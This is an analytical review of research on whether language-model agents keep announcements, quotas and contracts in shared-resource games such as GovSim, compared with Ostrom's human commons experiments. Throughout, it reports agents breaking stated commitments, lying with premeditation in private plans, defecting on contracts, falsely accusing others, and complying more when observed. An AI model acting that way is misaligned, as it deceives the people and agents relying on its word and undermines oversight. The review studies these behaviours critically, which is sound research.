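The sabotaging lies are also less alarming than they sound, because the category includes lies that made no difference. Shi and colleagues attribute sabotaging lies to fishers overshooting a limit that the announced catches would have respected, which is probably true of some. But with five fishers the limit is 15, and the other four can announce up to 20 between them. In 5 of the 21 possible totals (16 to 20), the lake collapses whatever the model does. A model that ignored its announcement would lie in five sixths of those cases, or about 20% of all scenarios. GPT-5-mini's sabotaging rate with five fishers was 21%, so nearly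 all of its sabotaging lies may have occurred when the lake would have collapsed anyway.

### Whether the models noticed

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the models acknowledged breaking their word. They had another model, GPT-5.1, read the short explanation that accompanied each lie and score it from 1 to 5. The scores cover 20,428 lies, counting each of the five answers to a question separately.

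| Score | What the explanation contains | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | A mention of announcements, but not of the departure | 4.3% |
| 3 | The departure in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Strategic reasoning, for instance about secrecy or others' lies | 11.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models break promises without verbalized awareness, and that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception. The scores only partly support this. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which scored 1 in more than 80% of their lies, account for much of the result. Explanations scored 1 or 2 are the majority for only four of the nine models. The claim about most models holds only if a score of 3 also counts as unaware, but that score means the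 model acknowledged the difference.

The prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so a model may have noticed its announcement without mentioning it. Two of the printed examples raise further doubts. In one, Qwen3-30B argues at length for keeping its promise to catch 0 fish and concludes that 0 is optimal, but the recorded catch is 5. The recorded action may be wrong. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had announced 2 fish and caught 0. Its explanation was that the others might take more than reported and destroy the lake. That explanation received a 5, the score for the most sophisticated deception, although the model caught less than it had announced.

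### From assigned announcements to negotiated quotas

The 56.6% figure is not an estimate of how often agents would break a quota they had negotiated, because the models didn't choose their announcements. A model could be assigned an announcement of 0 fish in its prompt, for instance, with no reason for having made it. The same prompt included an instruction to maximise the model's final payout, and since the game had only one round, lying could not reduce the others' trust in it later.

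Many of the announcements are also plans that no sensible group would agree on. In about a third of the commons scenarios with three fishers, the lake collapses if everyone does as announced, yet a model that reduces its catch to prevent this counts as having lied.

The scenario closest to a negotiated quota is 3, 3 and 3, which divides the whole limit equally. But it offers no temptation to take more, because a fisher that expects the others to take 3 loses everything by taking 4. In GovSim, an agent that takes 14 tons instead of 10 gains 4 tons immediately, and the lake still starts the next month with 92 tons. Even a separate lying rate for the 3, 3, 3 scenario would therefore reveal little about how agents behave when a small breach benefits them.

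Shi and colleagues anticipate the objection about assigned announcements. They explain that assigning them gave every model the same choices, and they argue that models that break assigned commitments "would likely also deviate from self-generated ones". This is plausible for a model that ignores announcements altogether. But a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep, which would lower the rate of broken commitments, or one meant to mislead the others, which could raise it. The experiment can't show which effect is larger because it contains no self-written announcements.

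In a direct test, a model would write an announcement and then choose its catch. A fresh copy of the model would be assigned the same announcement and choose its catch with everything else unchanged. Any difference in how often the two broke the announcement would come from whether the model had written it.

### Announcements that agents write themselves

A follow-up by the same research group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing real promises. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating the action it intended to take and what it would tell the others. The agents then made their announcements one after another before each chose an action. Afterwards, they saw what the others had done and gave each of them a trust score, which appeared in the next round's planning prompt. The models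 were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, with 20 runs for each combination of model and game.

In the commons game, Llama-4-Maverick broke 10.2% of its announcements. Claude Opus 4.6 broke 95% of its announcements in the first round and 41% by the end. Claude's first round is consistent with the prediction that models would also break announcements of their own, while Llama's result suggests that some models mostly keep them. Neither result is a conclusive test of the prediction, because the earlier study used different models and had no repeated rounds.

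The rates again count every difference between what an agent announced and what it did, whether the action was more or less cooperative than the announcement. This matters most in the diners' game, where each person gains by ordering the expensive dish but everyone does better if all order the cheap one. Llama agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, so they almost always cooperated despite being almost always dishonest.

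Mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents did the reverse in the same game. In the first round they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they truthfully announced the expensive dish. They were then perfectly honest and trusted one another more, but their payoffs were no better than before. A commons experiment could produce the same pattern if agents announced that they would overfish and then did so.

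Shi and colleagues also found that most broken announcements were premeditated, in that the agent's private plan already differed from what it then announced. In the games with the most lying, over 90% were. The instructions may have encouraged this planning, since they had agents give the intended action and the public statement as separate items. They also called the final decision the "ACTUAL action" and stressed that it was private.

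Some departures from an announced catch would be reasonable. The first agent to announce does so before hearing from the other four, and it may adjust its catch in response to what they say. An agent that accepts a quota at the end of a discussion has less justification for departing from it, because the others have already stated their positions.

Agents that treat announcements as binding can lose heavily to agents that don't. In the diners' game, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while the others earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. In a group that mixes models, the breach rate therefore needs to be measured separately for each model, since a low average could hide one model exploiting another.

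Contracts resemble negotiated quotas more than individual announcements do, because both sides rely on the same terms. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies contracts between a customer agent and a supplier agent. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the cooperative reference agent by defecting against their customer in up to 42% of games. The difficulty of fulfilling the contracts does not explain all the defections, since 93.6% of customers' defections and 55.6% of suppliers' were classified as deliberate in a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, made with the help of a language model.

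These models are recent and capable, so better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its agreements. But a contract between two parties differs from a quota among five, because a cheated customer knows who cheated it and can respond to that supplier alone. An agent that retaliates at the lake by taking more fish also hurts the three agents that kept to the quota.

### Declared attacks in a sustainability game

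Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied promises in a larger game with a shared resource. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry and military forces while drawing on a common biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. The agents believe green industry can restore it, but the program doesn't allow this. Each agent has about five neighbours in a network and can attack one of them per turn. A run lasts up to 40 turns.

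The main experiment compares five communication arrangements. In one, agents can't declare their intentions. In the other four, each agent can tell its neighbours whether it will attack next turn and, if so, whom. These four differ in whether the prompt explicitly permits lying and whether agents can see how truthful their neighbours have been.

The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did on the next turn. They found that 44% of declarations were false when agents had no explicit permission to lie, and 65% when they did. Most false declarations were either bluffs, where an agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, where it attacked someone else. Permission to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations.

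Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Declarations also include threats, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents broke their promises. That rate is the number of these betrayals divided by the number of peace promises. If only 4% of declarations had promised peace, for example, betrayals in 2% of declarations would mean that agents broke half of their promises.

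Here too, a mismatch is not always a lie. An agent declares its target one turn ahead, and before the attack the target may build up its forces or another agent may eliminate it. Dropping the attack could then be a sensible change of plan. The neighbours may even be better off, as when a fisher takes less than it announced.

Declarations still seem to have been useful, since the biosphere ran out in 40% of runs without them and 7% with them. But the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that declarations reorganised the conflict instead of calming it. When agents could see their neighbours' records of truthfulness, they lied about as often overall, but betrayals were rarer.

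The agents' declarations were about attacks, never about how much of the biosphere they would use. The study therefore shows that one small model often departs from its stated plans in a game with a shared resource, but it doesn't measure whether agents keep to a limit on their use of that resource. The other studies of self-made commitments don't test an agreed limit on a shared resource either. *When Agents Lie* uses a commons game, but each agent announces its own catch and none has to accept a common quota. In the contracting study, agents accept terms but don't share a resource.

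### When nobody can see the catch

In GovSim's standard game, the agents know that the mayor will announce every catch. An agent may keep its quota because it promised to, because it expects to earn more in the long run, or because the others would find out if it didn't. Hiding the harvests helps isolate the last reason.

In GovSim, this means switching off the mayor's report, which Piatti and colleagues left on in their main experiments. Anyone who turns it off must also edit the rules, where every agent reads that the group will learn each fisherman's catch at the end of the month. If that sentence stays in, the agents will still harvest as if the others could check their catch.

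A breach can still show in the stock, but the quota determines how large a breach an agent can hide. A cautious quota leaves the lake a safety margin, which a dishonest agent can use to overfish unnoticed. Under Kate's limit, one agent could exceed its 8 tons by 10 and the lake would still refill. If the quota is 10 tons and everyone else keeps to it, even one extra ton shows in the stock.

When harvests are hidden, an agent can also lie about how much it took. Luke could promise 10 tons, take 14, and then tell the group that he took 10. The experimenter should count the broken promise and the false report separately, since an agent might break a quota and admit it when asked.

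The closest evidence on visibility comes from a public goods game in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In five simulations of each condition, agents contributed about 60% of their 20 dollars when contributions were visible to everyone and about 35% when they were hidden. The game measured generosity, not whether agents kept promises. Agents may also have given less when contributions were hidden because they expected others to give less.

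The experimenter could let a group agree on a quota while the mayor is announcing catches, then copy the run just before the next harvest. The experimenter would tell the agents in one copy that the mayor will announce the catches as usual, and tell those in the other that nobody will see them. Both copies would have the same quota, notes and stock, so a higher breach rate in the second would show how much the agents' compliance depended on being observed.

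## Naming agents that take too much

When the mayor announces every catch, the agents can detect a breach and respond to it. Public reproach, or shaming, here means that the harvest report names an agent that took too much and the others then question it, criticise it or demand that it take less. The named agent keeps its fish and can harvest as usual the next month.

Reproach only criticizes an agent that takes too much, whereas a fine takes some of its earnings and exclusion stops it from harvesting. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a commons game with built-in punishment, where language-model agents judge from the context whether to punish. In such a game, an agent that harvests less after being criticized may be responding to the criticism itself or to the prospect of punishment.

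Reproach also differs from gossip, which *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines as passing on information about someone who is absent. At the lake, Luke hears what the others say about him and can answer.

Criticism takes nothing from an agent that harvested too much, but it could still change the next harvest. Luke may learn from it that 20 tons was too much, or take it as a warning that the others will stop holding back. The criticism may also end up in his notes and make the model more likely to answer with a lower number.

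### Two conversations with Luke

Piatti and colleagues print a conversation from their newcomer experiment. Luke, the newcomer, is instructed to care only about making money, not about whether the lake has fish in future, and to be willing to break the rules. The group has just caught 80 tons, 40 of them Luke's. John says he is concerned, particularly about Luke's catch, and asks him to consider adjusting the strategy. Luke concedes that his approach was "more aggressive" and proposes a meeting to discuss a sustainable plan.

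They are already in a meeting, and neither of them names a quota. The 20 tons left in the lake will double to 40, so the five agents can take only 4 tons each next month without shrinking the stock. Even if nobody fished for a month, the lake would recover only to 80 tons.

Piatti and colleagues present the conversation as an example of the newcomer learning to harvest less. But the conversation ends before the next harvest, so it shows only that Luke made a concession. They also plot a run in which the newcomer took a lot in month 4, its first month, and less afterwards. It is unclear whether the conversation comes from that run.

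All five fishery runs with a newcomer lasted the year. The other four agents may have cut their own catches to save the lake, so this doesn't show that reproach restrained the newcomer. In the pasture, the groups lasted 4.4 months on average, and the standard deviation implies that three of the five runs ended with the newcomer's first harvest. In those three runs, the grass was gone before anyone could criticise the newcomer.

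*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* reports the harvests before and after a conversation between Luke, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and four DeepSeek-V3 agents. When John asks why he took 20 tons, Luke says he was balancing a large catch against leaving enough fish, and suggests that the group set a limit. Kate proposes 10 tons each, and Emma, Jack and John agree.

| Agent | Catch before the conversation | Catch after it |
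|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 10 |
| Kate | 10 | 10 |
| Jack | 10 | 10 |
| Emma | 10 | 6 |
| Luke | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 46 |
| Stock before the harvest | 100 | 80 |

Luke halved his catch, but the group's quota of 10 tons per agent was too high. Kate had calculated it for a full lake, when the lake held only 80 tons and could sustain a catch of 8 tons per agent. The total catch of 46 tons left the lake with 68 tons the following month. Emma had supported the 10-ton limit but took only 6 tons, and the lake would have refilled if everyone had done the same. Nobody asked Luke to make up for his extra 10 tons.

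John's question was so mild that it barely counts as reproach, and something else may have reduced Luke's catch. When all five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, each took 20 tons in the first month, a fifth of the fish in the lake. An agent that always took a fifth would have taken 16 tons from a stock of 80, so the smaller stock probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 10 tons.

Kate's number is a more likely explanation. When the researchers told groups of GPT-4o-mini agents the sustainable amount, the agents harvested with perfect efficiency for the entire year. These groups had no offender to criticise, so GPT-4o-mini agents can evidently limit their harvest without being criticised once they have a figure.

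In another conversation from the same study, Luke admits that he took 20 tons to get ahead and accepts John's proposal of 10, but only "if everyone else does the same".

These conversations are individual examples chosen by the researchers, so they can't show how often reproach works. Reproach can also come too late. In the study's other mixed groups, those with three GPT-4o-mini agents lasted only one month, and those with four lasted 1.3 months on average.

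### How often agents criticise one another

In the conversations that Piatti and colleagues classified, excuses and punishment together made up about 1% of utterances, and no more than 3% for any model in any scenario. Large catches caused noticeable concern, but agents that harvested heavily usually avoided the subject, so the two agents named Luke who answered when asked may be unusual.

The 1% figure doesn't measure reproach, though. The classifier's punishment label covers imposing consequences for wrongdoing, and no label covers criticism alone. John's question to the newcomer could easily count as identifying a problem or as persuasion. A human reader also often disagreed with the labels, so they are too unreliable to measure such a rare category.

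A group could criticise every offender and still do so in only a small share of its messages. The standard settings allow up to ten messages a month, or 120 a year. If one agent broke the quota twice in a year when the group used all 120 messages, and another agent criticised it both times, those two messages would be less than 2% of the total. The share of breaches that drew criticism would be more informative.

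If reproach really was rare, the models may have been too polite to sanction anyone, or they may have had little reason to. The second explanation fits GPT-4o at the lake, where the agents rarely took more than their share when they could talk.

That explanation seems to fit the pasture less well. GPT-4-turbo's groups ran out of grass after two months in every run, yet excuses and punishment rounded to 0% of their utterances. But the agents usually ended up with similar totals, with an average equality of 93.6% over the three scenarios. If all five misjudged the pasture similarly, no single agent would have stood out as the offender.

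### Criticism in gossip experiments

Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of gossip was positive when 20 GPT-4o-mini agents discussed one another's participation in an energy-saving programme. This could be politeness, but the agents also had more good behaviour than bad to talk about, since about 85% of them were participating by the end of the runs.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that an agent's willingness to criticise depends on its model. In the main game, a donor can give up some of its own payoff to give a recipient a larger benefit. The same two agents never meet twice, so the recipient can't repay the donor or retaliate, but it publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones. When donors refused to help, reasoning models mostly criticised them, while chat models mostly made neutral comments.

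Gossip raised donations from about 5% of rounds to 86%, averaged over the eight models. Six of the models never donated without it. But without gossip, only the two participants knew what the donor had done, so the comparison combines the effect of revealing a refusal with the effect of criticising it.

Zhu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the words by replacing the messages with a signal of 0 or 1. Donations dropped sharply when the agents had no shared meaning for the digits. When the researchers specified that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models still donated less than they did with full messages. For those models, the explanation or tone in a full message seems to have raised donations more than a positive or negative rating alone.

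Nobody fined the donors in this game, but later partners could refuse to help a donor with a bad reputation. The reasoning models seem to have responded to this threat. When the game had a known end, which removes the incentive to protect a reputation, they mostly refused to donate even with gossip. The fishermen have no similar way to withhold help from Luke alone.

The study also doesn't show whether criticism reforms offenders. One test included an agent that always refused to donate and never spoke. The others helped it less as they encountered it more often, but its behaviour was fixed, so it couldn't improve.

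In another test, two such agents praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. Capable agents compared the accusations with their own experience and discounted the false ones. At the lake, the harvest report would expose a false accusation immediately, but if the experimenter switched it off, Luke could take 20 tons and blame Kate.

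Ren and colleagues tested what gossip adds when agents also keep written reputations of one another and can choose their partners. Across three games, removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, while removing the reputations but keeping gossip lowered it from 85–98% to 26–46%. Criticism may therefore have little lasting effect if agents don't record who was criticized. In GovSim, a lasting effect would depend on whether the criticism gets into the agents' notes.

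### Testing whether reproach works

A direct test would start with runs in which one agent, say Luke, takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each. The experimenter would copy each run just before the harvest report and continue the copies under six conditions.

| What the report reveals | Comments on past catches blocked | Comments allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Luke took 20 tons | The others know who did it but can't mention it | The others can question or criticise Luke |
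| One agent took 20 tons | Only Luke knows who did it | The others can criticise the breach but don't know whom to address |
| Nothing | The others can work out the total from the stock | The others can complain about the low stock |

In every condition, the agents could still discuss the next quota, and the program would tell them that the lake refills if each takes 6 tons. Without this information, criticism might seem to work when it had only taught Luke the limit.

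The experimenter would then measure how far Luke's next request exceeds 6 tons, and do the same for the other four. An agent that has just taken an unusually large amount may take less the next month anyway, but this shouldn't create a difference between the six copies, since they all start from the same breach. Following Luke for several months would also show whether he apologises, takes 6 tons once and then goes back to 20.

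If the models rarely criticise one another, allowing comments may not produce enough reproach to study. Researchers could then script Kate's messages. In different copies, she would ask Luke for his reason, tell him that his catch had left the others with fewer fish, or demand that he take nothing next month. The control would be a neutral message of similar length.

If the copies are treated as independent, the experiment would need about 93 breaches to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of offenders that exceed the quota again. With six copies of each breach, that makes 558 one-month continuations. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* put the cost of a GPT-4o run at $2.40 in January 2025, or about 20 cents a month for a twelve-month run. The continuations would cost roughly $110, plus the cost of the runs that produce the breaches.

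Rehm's experiment on laws that remove an agent from the fishery shows why it is useful to vary naming separately. In a follow-up that separated naming from timing, naming the agent had these effects on approval when the removal would happen later:

| Whom the law would remove | Approval without a name | Approval with a name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that is voting | 53.8% | 15.3% |
| Another agent | 56.1% | 50.6% |

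Naming an agent mainly changed that agent's own vote. The effect varied widely between models, from a fall of 47 percentage points to a rise of 13. Removal is a severe penalty, so these figures don't predict how an agent would respond to criticism. They still suggest measuring Luke's response separately from the others' and testing several models.

### When a named breach spreads

The other agents can also learn from the harvest report that overfishing pays. At a thousand dollars a ton, Luke earned $20,000 in the month when the others earned $10,000. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* includes this kind of learning in its game. More profitable strategies spread, and the language-model agents learn from descriptions of how their peers did.

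Even limited copying would seriously deplete the lake. If John and Kate each took 20 tons the next month while Luke, Jack and Emma each took 10, the group would catch 70 of the 80 tons. The lake would start the following month with only 20 tons.

Agents may also take more because they no longer trust the agreement. In one of the conversations above, Luke promised to take 10 tons only if everyone else did. An agent that made such a promise could reasonably abandon it once the report names someone who took more. In the run that shows Luke's harvests before and after the conversation, no other agent copied his 20-ton harvest, but that is only one run.

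The proposed test would detect this spread in the harvests of the other four agents. If nobody can comment and they take more when the report names Luke than when it reveals nothing, the report itself has encouraged overfishing. The anonymous report would show whether the name matters or whether knowing that someone took 20 tons is enough. If allowing comments then brings the others back to 6 tons, criticism has helped protect the agreement even if Luke ignores it. But if the comments are as mild as John's question, the others may learn that they will only be asked why if they take 20 tons.

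## Comparing the effect with talk among people

Researchers have run commons dilemmas with people since at least the 1970s, and one of the most reliable findings is that talk raises cooperation. The usual references are reviews by Sally (1995) and Balliet (2010). In experiments by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, which are among the most similar to the lake, participants shared a resource and could talk between decisions.

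### A commons made of tokens

In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested talk alone, fines alone, and one discussion after which participants could fine one another. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words.

In their game, eight players each receive 10 or 25 tokens per round. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, compares the tokens to working time, which a person can spend either harvesting a resource or earning a fixed wage in a factory. A token kept out of the resource earns 5 cents. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, give the formula for the rest. If the group invests X tokens in total, the resource pays out 23X − X²/4 cents, and each player's share is proportional to what that player put in. A player who invests x tokens therefore earns

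x(18 − X/4)

cents more than someone who keeps every token. The group's net yield is highest when it invests 36 tokens, or 4.5 per player.

| Tokens each player invests | Group total | Net gain per player, in cents | Share of the maximum net yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 36 | 40.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 64 | 16 | 39.5% |
| 9 | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 80 | −20 | −49% |

For selfish players, the equilibrium is to invest eight tokens each, because nobody can then gain by changing only their own investment. A score of 0% means the group earned the same as it would have by leaving the resource alone, and a group that invests too much can score below zero.

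Without talk, groups with 10 tokens per player averaged 37% of the maximum, close to the selfish equilibrium. Groups with 25 tokens per player averaged −3%. Yields rose and fell around these averages in a cycle that the theory did not predict. Players invested more and more until the yield fell sharply, cut back, and then started again.

Some players said afterwards that they invested more whenever the last round's return was above 5 cents a token, and less when it was below. That rule is enough to produce a cycle. At the equilibrium of 64 tokens, each token in the resource returns 7 cents, so players following the rule invest more. If they all invest 10, the return drops to 3 cents and they cut back. Ostrom also describes a 1997 simulation by Peter Deadman, in which artificial agents following rules of this kind reproduced both the cycle and the gap between the 10-token and 25-token games.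 Since such simple programs can match people who play in silence, a language model that did the same would show little. The more demanding comparison is how its behaviour changes once the players can talk.

### What changed when people could talk

In the sessions with repeated discussion, participants first played ten silent rounds. The experimenters then announced that the group would hold an open discussion before each remaining round. The participants left their terminals, sat facing one another, and went back afterwards to enter their decisions anonymously. Ostrom's 1998 paper gives these results, mostly from a 1994 book on the same series of experiments:

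| Condition | Tokens per player | Share of the maximum net yield | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 10 | 37% | No agreements |
| Discussion before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| No talk | 25 | −3% | No agreements |
| Discussion before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | No agreements |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not reported |
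| Group agreed on its own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group had the same choice but did not agree | 25 | 56% | 42% |

The 1992 experiments also included a single discussion without fines, but the 1998 paper gives no separate result for it. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 85% in the combined condition came from the discussion rather than the fines that followed.

When people could talk, the yield rose by about 63 percentage points with 10 tokens and 65 with 25. Part of the rise with 25 tokens may have come from practice. Ostrom notes that silent 25-token groups did far worse than the selfish equilibrium in early rounds and approached it only later. If practice alone would have brought them to that equilibrium, where the yield is 39.5%, talk added only about 22 points. The 10-token groups were already near the equilibrium without talk, so practice is a much less likely explanation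 for their rise.

A low baseline can exaggerate the benefit of talk in other experiments too. The magazine Reason calculated that communication alone increased harvests by 66% in a token-harvesting experiment, but for its baseline it assumed that all six sessions would have done as badly as the worst silent game.

The larger endowment also makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose seven players invest 4.5 tokens each. If the eighth does the same, that player gains 40.5 cents. With 10 tokens, the eighth player can gain about 76 cents by investing all of them, which reduces the others' gains to 34 cents each. With 25 tokens, that player can gain about 102 cents by investing 20, which reduces the others' gains to 23 cents each. This helps explain why agreements broke down more often with 25 tokens and why the breaches cost more.

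At the lake, an agent can ask for all 100 tons, so the 25-token game is the closer match. Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, report the same contrast, with nearly 100% of the best possible yield at small endowments and about 60% at large ones. They also point out that most extensions of Ostrom's design use the small endowment, so the literature may overstate how much talk helps when players can take a great deal.

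Talk was also free in these sessions. Ostrom and Walker (1991), in *Communication in a Commons*, describe three experiments in which groups had to pay for the opportunity to talk. All the groups secured this opportunity to some degree and used the resource significantly more efficiently as a result, but the cost made it harder for them to agree on a joint strategy or deal with people who had cheated. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, object that most experiments make talk free even though it is costly in real commons.

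### Reproaching someone nobody can identify

After each round, participants in the talking sessions learned the group's total investment but not how much each person had invested, so they could tell that someone had broken the agreement but could not identify the person.

Participants could not see one another's individual decisions, but they still complained when someone broke the agreement. Ostrom quotes one as saying that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". According to her, such remarks were often enough to bring the offender back to the promised level. The researchers could see individual decisions, so they could check whether an offender changed course.

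The experiment had no condition in which people could discuss investments but not complain. Some offenders might have returned to the agreement even if nobody had reproached them, for instance because they only wanted to try a higher investment once. Still, the contrast with John's mild question to Luke is large.

At a breach rate of 5% (19 of 368 decisions, over 46 rounds of eight players), players would see at least one breach in about a third of rounds if breaches were independent. At 13%, they would see one in two thirds of rounds. The groups therefore had to keep renewing their agreements after someone had broken them, and according to Ostrom they did not use trigger strategies. The threat that makes restraint an equilibrium in theory was apparently not what kept these groups cooperating.

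A breach does less harm in the token game than at the lake, because the token game's resource returns to the same state every round and the group loses only that round's yield. People who kept their promises just as often at the lake could do worse there unless they also recalculated the quota after every breach.

### Whether talk needs fines behind it

Participants in the fines experiments could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another player. They could see each player's investments, so they knew whom to punish. People paid to fine others, although selfish players never should, and they did so more often when the fee was low or the fine was large relative to the fee. They mostly fined those who had invested heavily. A few people who had been fined seem to have taken blind revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of punishing them.

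Falk and colleagues write that the chance to sanction "strongly improves" the prospects for cooperation. Their figures support this only before fees and fines are subtracted, because without talk these used up everything the groups gained. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, studied a public goods game where returns were not simply proportional to contributions. Punishment by other players did not raise cooperation or yield, whether or not the players could also talk. Talk was significantly more effective than punishment.

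The groups that chose their own fines did better than any other 25-token groups in Ostrom's account, but this is weak evidence that fines help. Only six groups had the choice, and four of them adopted an agreement with fines. The groups that reached 93% may have been the ones whose members already found it easy to agree. Their members had also played the game before.

In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues offer a reason talk can make fines seem unnecessary. In their experiment, 288 students managed a simulated resource for real money. Some groups began without talk or punishment, some with both, and some with punishment alone. The first two kinds of group soon reached moderate cooperation through voluntary agreements, but these agreements kept them from discovering how punishment could help them do better. When facilitators prompted groups to discuss whether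 and why to punish, those that had already experienced a failure learned from it and developed more sophisticated systems, such as coordinated sanctions. This suggests that a group may stop looking for a better agreement once it has one that works moderately well.

Communities outside the laboratory often choose rules that make cheating easy to see, an advantage the quotas at the lake do not have. Janssen and colleagues cite lobster fishers in Maine, who have permanent spots within a bay, so a stranger's pot in someone's territory is itself evidence of a breach. On some irrigation systems, farmers open their gates at fixed times, and a farmer who gets no water in his slot knows somebody else is taking it.

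### Why talk might work among people

One explanation is that people use the discussion to understand the game. Ostrom reports that participants first explained to one another how their investments affected the group's result, then looked for the best joint strategy. Such explanations could help a great deal with a payoff formula like the one above. But better understanding can't be the whole explanation, since talk also raised cooperation in some other dilemmas where researchers ruled it out as the cause.

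Ostrom puts more weight on commitment. Most participants cut their investment after merely promising to, even though breaking the promise would have earned them more. They became angry at evidence that others had broken their promises. She takes this as a sign that they had internalised a norm of keeping promises.

*Not Me or Thee but WE* (Dawes, van de Kragt and Orbell, 1988) argues for group identity, the idea that conversation can turn strangers into a group whose members care about its joint result. If so, talking about almost anything would help, including a village festival. The other explanations imply that the conversation has to concern the resource. In an experiment with language models, the condition with irrelevant talk would therefore test for group identity as well as for the effects of extra text.

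Talk could also matter because it reveals intentions. Many people cooperate if they expect others to, so they need to know what the others plan to do. Falk and colleagues formalise this with a model in which people care about fairness as well as money. A player's utility is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − (αᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0),

where πᵢ is the player's own payoff, n is the number of players, and the sums run over the other players. The α term is the discomfort of earning less than others, and the β term is the usually smaller discomfort of earning more. A selfish player has zero for both. In a two-person game, someone with β = 0.5 would be just indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner.

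For the token game, the model gives the degree of fairness an agreement needs. Suppose everyone invests 4.5 tokens and one player considers investing slightly more. The player's own payoff would rise at a rate of 7.875 cents per extra token, and their lead over every other player would grow at a rate of 9 cents. The player keeps to the agreement only if 9β is at least 7.875, so β must be at least 0.875. If everyone's β is 0.6, the group can't sustain the best outcome, but it can sustain an agreement to invest about 6.9 tokens each, which yields 73% of the maximum.

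Investing 8 tokens each remains an equilibrium for these fair-minded players, because nobody wants to hold back alone and fall behind the others. But they also have a better equilibrium, and talk can help them settle on it. Unlike the trigger strategy at the lake, this works even in a final round, when there is no future cooperation left to lose. Falk and colleagues tested their model on final rounds for that reason.

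In a public goods experiment that compared several ways for people to communicate, conversation raised contributions substantially, but non-binding announcements of possible contributions had almost no net effect. Participants could revise their numbers immediately, which may have made the numbers less believable. Even so, the result suggests that conversation does more than reveal intentions, perhaps by giving people an explanation, a promise or a sense of belonging to the group.

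### Putting people and models on one scale

GovSim's efficiency is the closest measure to the net yield in the human experiments, because both compare a group's earnings with the most it could have earned. Unlike over-usage, both also are lower when a group harvests too little. In the token game, for example, a group that invests only 18 tokens gets 75% of the maximum.

The two scales have different zero points, though. Five agents who empty the lake in the first month still have an efficiency of 16.7%. A rough correction is to rescale an efficiency of u per cent as

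(u − 16.7)/83.3,

so that immediate collapse scores 0% and a perfect harvest 100%. GPT-4o's efficiency with talk, 55% on average over the three scenarios, becomes 46%. The 16.7% is a floor only for groups that take too much. Agents that never fished at all would have an efficiency of 0% and a rescaled score of −20%.

Selfish agents would also empty the lake at once if there were only one month. The equivalent point in the token game is the selfish equilibrium, which yields 39.5% of the maximum, so the same correction turns a human score of s per cent into (s − 39.5)/60.5.

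| Group | Rescaled score, no talk | Rescaled score, with talk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 10 tokens | −4% | About 100% | About 104 points |
| People, 25 tokens | −70% | 37% | 107 points |

On this scale, GPT-4o's groups scored 46% with talk, slightly better than people with 25 tokens. But talk seems to have contributed far less to the models' efficiency than to people's. In the GovSim ablation, the four models' efficiency was only 4 points lower without talk, or about 5 points after rescaling, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.398).

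The difference is not statistically significant, but there could still be a useful effect. If the p-value comes from a conventional test with roughly normal errors, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −5 to 13 points, or −6 to 16 after rescaling. Accounting for the similarity between runs of the same model in the same scenario would probably widen the interval. Even so, an effect as large as the one among people would be hard to reconcile with these data.

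The gap between people and models is smaller if practice explains part of the human gain. If a 25-token group would have reached the selfish equilibrium without talk, then talk added 37 points rather than 107. That is still more than twice the upper end of the rough interval for the models.

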